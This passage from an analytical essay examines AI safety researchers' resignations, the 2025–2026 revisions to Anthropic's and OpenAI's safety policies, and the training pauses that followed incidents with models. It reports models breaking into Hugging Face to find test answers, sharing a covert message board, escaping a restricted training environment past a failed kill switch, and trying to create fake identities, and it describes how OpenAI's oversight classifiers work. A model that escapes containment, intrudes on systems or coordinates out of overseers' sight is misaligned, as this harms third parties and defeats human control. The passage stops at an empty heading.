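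Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). If he is right, better evidence of danger might change minds at OpenAI but would do less at Anthropic, where people already accept the danger and give it as a reason to stay ahead.

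He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a safety rule, and in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing ahead. His resignation therefore reflects a prediction about Anthropic, made after four months of working there, rather than something it had done.

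Coxon also used his resignation to speak out, calling on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) observed that others had given similar warnings before. This time, two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with part of what Coxon said.

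Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In the remarks Nolan quotes, both men agree with Coxon about the size of the danger and the lack of a solution, but neither repeats his charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

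Their statements are in some ways more informative than his, because Hubinger was admitting a weakness in work he helps lead, and both men still had to face their managers the next day. His figure was not new evidence about AI, however. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that losing control of AI would lead to extinction or something similarly severe.

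### Evidence, authority, conscience and money

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked for the same company, had signed the same letter and broadly agreed about the danger, but only Coxon left. The technical lens explains their alarm, and could also explain their different choices if they disagreed about consequences. Someone who thinks a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer has a good reason to stay, and Coxon no longer trusted that argument. Evidence about how rivals respond to Anthropic might settle that disagreement, but it is hard to get, so for now the choice probably depends a good deal on personal conviction.

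Lost resources and authority better explain the OpenAI departures of 2024. Leike might have stayed longer if he had received the chips he was promised, although he also wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time. Campbell might have stayed if her team had not been disbanded. The personal lens fits Kokotajlo, who complained about the people in charge, and Sharma, who wrote mostly about values.

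Money seems a poor explanation for Coxon's exit. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their equity vests, and he left two months short of that. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it more likely that he was sincere, but has no bearing on whether he was right. Money may better explain why other worried people stay. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan said could approach $2 trillion, and an employee whose shares have not vested has a strong reason to wait.

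An analyst using the organizational lens could have predicted that people would leave after their team lost its budget or independence, as happened twice at OpenAI in 2024. To predict Coxon's resignation, the analyst would have needed to know his state of mind, because nobody had cut his team or reduced his authority.

### What a resignation can prove

News reports cover researchers who leave with a warning, but few of those who leave for ordinary reasons such as a better salary. Kahn counted at least eight safety researchers, including Sutskever and Leike, who had left OpenAI within a few months. Whether that is a lot depends on the size of the group. Suppose 15% of a company's researchers leave each year. If it employs 100 safety researchers, it should expect to lose seven or eight in six months. If it employs 40, it should expect to lose three, so losing eight would be a warning sign.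 Even then, an analyst would need to know how often the company's other researchers leave, because researchers of all kinds might be moving to the same competitor.

A resignation is evidence of carelessness only if it is more likely at a careless lab than at a careful one. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be careless or careful, and that someone resigns with a public warning in 60% of years at careless labs and 40% of years at careful ones. After a year with such a resignation, the observer should raise their estimate that the lab is careless from 50% to 60%. But a careful lab may hire many people who worry about AI, and they may be more likely to resign on principle. If that raises the careful lab's rate to 60% too, a resignation is no evidence of which kind of lab it is. For this reason, and because of OpenAI's old exit terms, counting public resignations is a bad way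 to compare the two companies.

Specific claims by departing staff are better evidence than the resignation itself. Leike's complaint that his team struggled to get computing power was specific enough to check, and other people who knew the team's work confirmed it. Sharma's remark about values is too general to check.

A departing employee's next job can also help show what they objected to. By July 2026 Leike was working at Anthropic and Sutskever at another AI company, Safe Superintelligence, so they probably objected more to OpenAI than to building advanced AI. A job at a rival also gives people a reason to disparage their old employer, so claims made after such a move need more checking. Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic when he decided that neither was acting responsibly.

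### Whether departures changed what companies did

OpenAI's retreat on its exit agreements is the clearest change in conduct after a departure. Within a week of the Vox report, the company withdrew the terms that Vox had exposed. Publicity probably caused at least the speed and breadth of the change. Altman said OpenAI was already updating its exit paperwork, which could explain new wording in future contracts but is less likely to explain why the company wrote to its former employees that week, with an apology from its chief strategy officer. The change concerned employees' rights and did not give the Superalignment researchers more chips.

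The events of 2026 are harder to interpret. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to growing concern among staff. But both companies had discovered that their models had broken into real computer systems, which was reason enough to stop and investigate. The break-ins also alarmed employees, so the letter and the pauses may have had the same cause. Coxon's resignation cannot have caused the pauses, because they began before he left.

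If Anthropic had changed its training plans soon after Coxon left, and OpenAI had faced similar incidents but changed nothing, his resignation would be a plausible cause of the change. If both companies had made the same change in the same week, the incidents or government pressure would be more likely causes.

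## How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their safety policies

By the time Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn the safety rule it was finding hardest to keep. Since September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had committed it to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not protect them well enough. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, turned most of that commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had rewritten its own safety framework and allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival behaved less carefully.

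### The duty to pause and its escape clause

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes the first version's central promise, which was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. Scaling means training larger and more capable models, so the promise covered training as well as release. Weak security alone could trigger a pause, even if the filters on a model's answers worked perfectly.

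A footnote in Anthropic's policy contained an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, traces how the clause's wording changed. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have qualified. Anthropic also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

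Version 2.0, in October 2024, greatly widened the clause. Anthropic could now lower its requirements if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In return, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Suppose a rival was about to release a model without filters that helped novices make biological weapons. The first version would have required Anthropic to keep its own filters or hold its model back, but under version 2.0 it could remove those filters by arguing that attackers would simply use the rival's model.

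METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had already recommended such a clause in 2023, in a post introducing the kind of policy that Holden Karnofsky had helped it develop. In METR's version, a careful developer could keep scaling if its rivals had become too dangerous and it had exhausted other remedies, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy was much stricter, so people who read it in 2023 had good reason to think that ordinary competition would not release the company from its promise.

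The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company relaxed smaller requirements too. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum interval for one kind of comprehensive testing from three months to six, because the old schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequency over quality. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get help through a jailbreak than through theft.

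Each change had a plausible reason, but both 2025 changes relaxed a requirement shortly before Anthropic would have had to meet it. An analyst using the organizational lens could have predicted from this record that the company would also revise the ASL-4 requirements before they took effect.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The main differences are these:

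| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training or delay release if the required protections are not ready | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise a pause is optional |
| Biological and chemical weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of weights by states | A duty to reach a higher security standard at later thresholds | A recommendation for the industry |
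| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, with the written case a recommendation for the industry |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

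Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for anonymous complaints and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. According to Williams and Freund, the main change is the starting point for future models. Version 2 set strong requirements that Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them. The current policy sets weaker ones, which Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

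Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though only for as long as it has a significant lead. In the second, all the competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic must match their safety. Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Such a race is probably the most dangerous situation, but Anthropic expects a pause to do the least good there.

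These duties also depend on what counts as "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if using AI to do AI research has probably doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal period, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in the same period. In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic specified that a steady overall pace would not count as doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A lab could therefore depend heavily on AI to do its research for some time before either duty to delay applied.

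In a Risk Report, Anthropic must assess the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If its decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects most of the directors, must approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, though since April 2026 the trust can also ask for one. The roadmap lists goals such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly but says these goals are not commitments.

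### Rivals, security and the grey zone

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one developer paused and the others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Karnofsky also thought that trust alone would not solve the problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. In his view, the AI race was therefore not simply the prisoner's dilemma that people often compare it to, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, and each races only because it cannot trust the other.

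Security was another obstacle. Anthropic (2026) cited a report by the research organization RAND that ranks security from SL1 to SL5. SL5 is meant to stop the most capable state hackers when theft is a top priority for them. RAND considered this level "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without either severe limits on who could use the models or a pause that might last years.

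The third difficulty was the grey zone, in which a company can show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the company would add safeguards and use its test results to persuade governments to act. But its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic cannot make a strong argument that they are safe, though passing does not prove that they are dangerous. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Karnofsky feared that if Anthropic paused on evidence like this, people would think it was raising a false alarm.

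A commenter on his essay, aysja, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if nobody can measure the risk, companies should be more cautious because they can't know whether their next model is safe. This objection is strong because the grey zone makes a pause hard to justify to outsiders without making it any safer to continue.

Another commenter compared the old policy to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating may help nobody once an enemy has launched its missiles, but a believable threat to retaliate can prevent the launch. In the same way, a believable promise to pause might have discouraged others from racing, so Anthropic could not judge the promise only by whether a pause would help once the race was under way. The commenter was not sure the promise would have worked. The comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic's rivals would have had little to fear from its pause.

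The technical lens explains the direction of the change better than its date. METR had already described the problem of less careful rivals in 2023. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, neither a rise in the danger from current models nor recent news about regulation prompted the revision. But the prospect of government help had faded since 2023. Anthropic wrote its first policy a few months after prominent scientists began to warn of catastrophe, and shortly before a British summit on AI safety and a US executive order. Karnofsky hoped then for a much stronger political response, but by his own account he gave up that hope well before February 2026.

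### Pressure inside Anthropic

Karnofsky gives two accounts of how the old policy affected Anthropic's staff. In the positive one, the policy got departments with other priorities to work together on making models hard to misuse, for example before the ASL-3 launch. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people across the company. When someone proposed exempting a customer from a filter, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report.

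He was less satisfied with the effect on security. Some employees believed that ASL-3 was meant to stop even a skilled colleague with authorized access from stealing the weights, while others had a lower standard in mind. He thought Anthropic would probably have met the lower standard without its elaborate limits on outgoing data. He also worried that the focus on weights had diverted effort from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

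The bad account concerns ASL-4. Its goals seemed "daunting and abstract", and staff lost the urgency they had felt about ASL-3. They could gamble on long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. If Anthropic concluded a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, and later explained that he meant psychological pressure, such as the wish to avoid admitting a mistake, rather than orders from executives.

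Nobody outside Anthropic can check how strong this pressure was, and the story supports the change Karnofsky wanted. But the story also embarrasses Anthropic, because it gives outsiders a reason to doubt the company's past reports that its models were below the thresholds. It also fits thezvi's observation from outside that, by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, the company already seemed to be relying mostly on arguments it found reasonable.

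In aysja's view, the pressure showed that Anthropic could not govern itself, and removing the penalty for an honest answer was the wrong remedy. The company would now find it easier to admit that a model was dangerous, but also easier to release that model. Even the gain in honesty may be limited, because reporting high risk could still frighten customers, investors and regulators.

The best evidence for the organizational lens is that Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, which it had already built at what it called a reasonable cost, and gave up the requirements that might have forced it to stop. To explain this on technical grounds alone, one would have to show that the protections it kept were the ones most worth having, and even Karnofsky had doubts about the work on jailbreaks.

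### Karnofsky's role and the question of money

Karnofsky began to push for the new policy in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic full-time, and led the work on it. He took "significant responsibility" for the result. He did not work at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, so he was not reversing his own promise. He wrote that he would have favored a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

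But Karnofsky could not change the policy alone. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Others at Anthropic also supported this revision, including Sam Bowman, a researcher who wrote that the company had misjudged the political environment of 2026. Someone else in Karnofsky's job would probably have met the same obstacles with ASL-4 and proposed loosening the requirements somewhat. The personal lens is more useful for explaining the timing. Karnofsky called the process "very long and effortful" and wished it had been much faster, which suggests that without him the old policy would have lasted longer, perhaps until a model was about to cross a threshold.

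One commenter was astonished that people had discussed the change at such length without mentioning money. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and so did Karnofsky through his wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that the old policy had given the employees who defended it "social license" to work at Anthropic, and that they were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars each.

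Another commenter suggested a more generous motive, that people at Anthropic might see a successful share sale as a way to pay for safety research on a much larger scale, because of pledges to give away 80% of their wealth. The commenter was unsure whether to endorse this reasoning and noted that it would be suspiciously convenient for anyone holding shares. Karnofsky's essay addresses the company's interests but not his own. He thought Anthropic should balance safety against business needs, since otherwise it would fall behind and other developers would not copy its practices.

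The charge is a fair warning about bias, but people could reach the same conclusion without owning Anthropic shares. Habryka, one of the company's harshest critics, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Williams and Freund largely accepted the argument about rivals. Money might better explain why Anthropic did not then do what Habryka wanted, which was to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause. That would have cost its shareholders far more than a new policy did.

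### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Habryka reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Some also told him that the company aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not. He replied that this was unachievable and that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. He said he had made this forecast repeatedly at the time, online and at events, and he named another researcher who he thought could confirm it.

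A written argument online about the policy's first version gives better evidence of what Anthropic's staff were claiming. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. He pointed to the promise to pause and to a commitment to develop, by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, conditions for halting after that level. He also thought there was a substantial chance the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on that forecast, and by April 2026 traders put the chance at about zero.

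After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said people had misread him. He said he had meant only that the document stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka answered with a hypothetical about his own forum. A user worries that the site might share private messages with outsiders, and Habryka tells the user that the privacy policy clearly forbids it. A week later, Habryka uses his right to amend the policy and hands over the messages. The user would feel cheated, even though what Habryka said about the policy was true when he said it.

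The analogy is persuasive about the word "commit", but the forum's user suffers the harm as soon as the policy changes. Anthropic announced its change in advance, and nobody in the dispute showed that the company had trained or released a model that the old policy would have forbidden. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in the complaint that people had made career decisions because of the promise, but he had seen few details of who promised what to whom, and he asked for specifics.

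Anthropic's own summary of version 2.0 mentions "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, so the impression that the company had bound itself did not come only from employees. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The commitment that Hubinger cited about conditions beyond ASL-3 closely resembles the one that Anthropic dropped in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3. On this evidence, Anthropic followed its own rules for changing the policy but broke a promise in the ordinary sense of the word.

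Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because they thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favorably by comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which they thought unlikely. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to play down how much its own models added to the danger. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone and offer more transparency in return, which they preferred.

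They still worried that Anthropic would be assessing itself, and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also thought that a company that blames its choices on a lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation.

### The November 2026 statement

The dispute reached a much wider public on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a long list of scientists, lawyers and technologists said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

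The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the AI race, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. The organizer, a San Francisco nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety, described the signers as a "rare coalition" in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organizer's own charges included Anthropic's decision in February to remove its unilateral commitments to pause.

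That charge is accurate, except for the word "quietly" in the statement. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on its website and explained which parts of the old policy had failed, and Karnofsky published thousands of words defending the new version. "Quietly" better describes the smaller changes of 2025, since few people outside the field would have read the changelog. The range of signers shows how widely distrust of Anthropic had spread, but they disagree about so much else that their statement gives little guidance on what a safe company would have done instead.

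Anthropic had answered similar criticism two months earlier, after Coxon resigned. A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to the RSP, which the newspaper described as setting out when to slow development. By then, the RSP provided for slowing only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

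### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's change came first and was smaller. In April 2025 it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall danger had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to it. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

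OpenAI's clause is much closer to Anthropic's policy of October 2024 than to version 3.0. Like the October 2024 policy, it keeps the strict rule in place until a rival behaves badly. Anthropic's clause could apply sooner, when a rival was only about to cross a threshold, and it included a duty to lobby for regulation. OpenAI's clause sets a minimum, because the company must remain more careful than the rival. But that minimum could keep falling if several labs used such a clause in turn. A lab that stayed slightly more careful than a careless rival would still be less careful than before, and a third company could then relax its safeguards to just above that lab's level.

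The technical lens explains why both companies' policies include clauses about rivals. A safeguard at either company prevents less harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. An analyst who knew in 2024 that the leading labs had similar capabilities, and that no law required them to use the same safeguards, could have predicted such clauses. Imitation is another possible explanation, since many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and OpenAI may have borrowed the escape clause too.

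The same lens does not explain everything that Anthropic did in 2026. Its existing clause let it respond to a careless rival, so the argument about rivals did not by itself require a new policy. Karnofsky also gave organizational reasons for replacing the clause instead of waiting to use it. Staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and the old rules would have kept them under pressure to find that models were below the thresholds. The same reasons may apply to OpenAI, but its announcement did not describe any such pressures or name anyone who had pushed for the clause, so it offers little evidence for an organizational or personal explanation.

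How OpenAI used the clause would be more informative than how the clause is worded. Suppose a rival released a model that gave dangerous help with biology and had no filters. The technical lens predicts that OpenAI would relax only its biology safeguards, and only if the people those safeguards were meant to stop could use the rival's model. The organizational lens predicts that OpenAI would relax whichever safeguards were driving away the most customers.

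## Calls for a slowdown and pauses in training in 2026

In his February 2026 essay defending Anthropic's new policy, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause, or slow down significantly, because of a policy like the old RSP. Six months later OpenAI paused some of its training, and in November Anthropic postponed the training of its next model.

In February each lens gave a reason to agree with him. Under the technical lens, a lab would stop training only if new evidence showed that training itself was dangerous, because a halt would otherwise mainly help its rivals. Under the organizational lens, work would continue unless a rule required someone to stop it, and a company preparing to sell shares would be especially reluctant. Under the personal lens, a pause would require a chief executive to change his mind. Dario Amodei had published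 grave warnings in January, but Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticized him for reportedly planning a stock-market listing that would weaken the governance he called crucial.

### Incidents during testing

In July, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face involving GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The models were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and OpenAI disabled the prototype. After the break-in, OpenAI discovered that for months it had trained models that shared what amounted to a message board, according to *The Pacing of the Frontier* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

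Other companies had similar problems. Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system after an outside testing company made a configuration error, according to a report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its own tests, such as attempts to create fake identities online. Most came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). But only OpenAI's models had gained internet access on their own. In the other recent cases, people had given the model access, deliberately or by mistake, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

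Much of the earlier safety debate concerned what the public might do with a released model. But a model that attacks a real company during a test causes harm before anyone decides whether to release it, so delaying the launch would not prevent that harm. Under the technical lens, the incidents could therefore justify a pause in training.

### OpenAI's training pause in August

The first slowdown concerned Astra, an unreleased model unrelated to the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

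Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model poses a critical cybersecurity risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*).

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many research projects related to Astra or hacking, until they could meet a tougher security standard (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Smaller training runs and tests continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

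The company used the pause to work on security and monitoring. One set of classifiers now monitors its models' internal activity and tool use, and sends anything unusual to a more advanced set, which alerts researchers. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behavior. Staff then have 30 minutes to stop the activity unless they can rule out that it is malicious. Deutscher reports that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a job running on 10,000 chips would need about 2,000 more. The monitoring still requires this extra computing power after the pause, which in the long run may matter more to OpenAI than the two lost weeks.

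A written policy may not have required all this. Fortune reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at the critical threshold. That commitment covers Astra, but OpenAI had only what it called preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). The company treated an uncertain result as a reason to act, much as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4. The two-week pause also covered other models, and OpenAI gave a more general reason for it, citing the growing risk of developing and testing capable models internally.

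The order of events is some evidence that the policy mattered. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in by July 21, but it announced the slowdown on August 7, after a different model produced a test result that required action under OpenAI's framework. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI had an obvious reason to say this, and investigating a break-in takes time, so the incident may still have been the main cause of the wider pause.

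Nobody has said publicly who at OpenAI proposed the pause. Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained it to reporters, and Sam Altman wrote on X that the whole field needed shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

Anthropic, by contrast, said that week that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a bold claim after the British tests of Mythos 5. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic had also paused some training, but that pause is much less well documented than OpenAI's.

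Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic is useful because they faced similar dangers in the same summer. The technical evidence differed somewhat, since OpenAI's models had broken out by themselves. OpenAI also still had a rule that called for a halt at a certain threshold, whereas Anthropic had dropped most of its duty to pause in February. Either difference could explain why OpenAI stopped more work, so this case cannot separate the technical lens from the organizational one.

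### The statements of September 12

By September the argument had moved from particular models to the pace of the whole industry. Jacob Coxon's resignation had brought the subject to a huge audience, and by September 11 OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for slower development (Cawley 2026, *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*). The next morning Amodei published an essay with a similar demand.

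In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for a slowdown. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of badly aligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

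Amodei had thought that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous ones. He now considered models a "gold mine" for safety research and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check what a company does but does not slow development by itself. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, so a company could follow his advice and still train and release new models if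 it took enough time to make them safe.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, though he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that afternoon and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. In the remarks Berkowitz quotes, neither Musk nor Hassabis announced a pause or delay.

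Altman also told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. *Fortune*'s *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety should determine OpenAI's speed, whatever the business pressure. Postponing a listing is a bigger sacrifice than posting on X, so it is better evidence that he meant what he said. But the delay doesn't slow training, and a company can have several reasons to delay going public.

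### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20, eight days after the essay, an internal OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch also failed. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models.

On October 23, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems, after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Existing products stayed on sale during the halt, which lasted about a month.

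In August, OpenAI said it was improving the barriers between its riskiest work and the internet. The September escape suggests that the company had not finished the improvements two weeks later, or that it had missed a weakness. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to the incident and mentions no threshold in a safety framework. A second escape in three months would have been a good reason to pause even without a framework.

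This pause fits the technical lens best. OpenAI halted the affected work after new evidence arrived, then restarted it under conditions aimed at the weakness that evidence had revealed. The organizational lens fits less well. OpenAI had set up monitoring routines in August, but these required staff to stop suspicious activity, not to halt the company's most important training for a month.

### New models and faster development

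The labs kept releasing models that autumn, in late September and in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Months can pass between training and release, so these launches partly reflect decisions made before the essay, though they look bad for companies whose leaders had just called for a slower pace. In August, OpenAI had said only that it would add safeguards and tests before releasing Astra. Altman, like Amodei, insisted that pacing did not mean stopping innovation (Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

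Evidence about the speed of development is more troubling. On November 5, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Because the comparison is with the previous year, it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after September 12. Its speed could have fallen from three times the old rate in August to twice the old rate in November. But the finding shows how little a modest slowdown might achieve. A lab that works at twice last year's rate but stops completely for six weeks would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress over the year, because its 46 working weeks would equal 92 weeks at the old rate.

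The figure also resembles the doubling that Anthropic's policy uses to help define a "highly capable" model. But the group may have measured something else, and faster development can also come from more staff or chips. Even if Anthropic had such a model, it would have to delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

### Anthropic's delay

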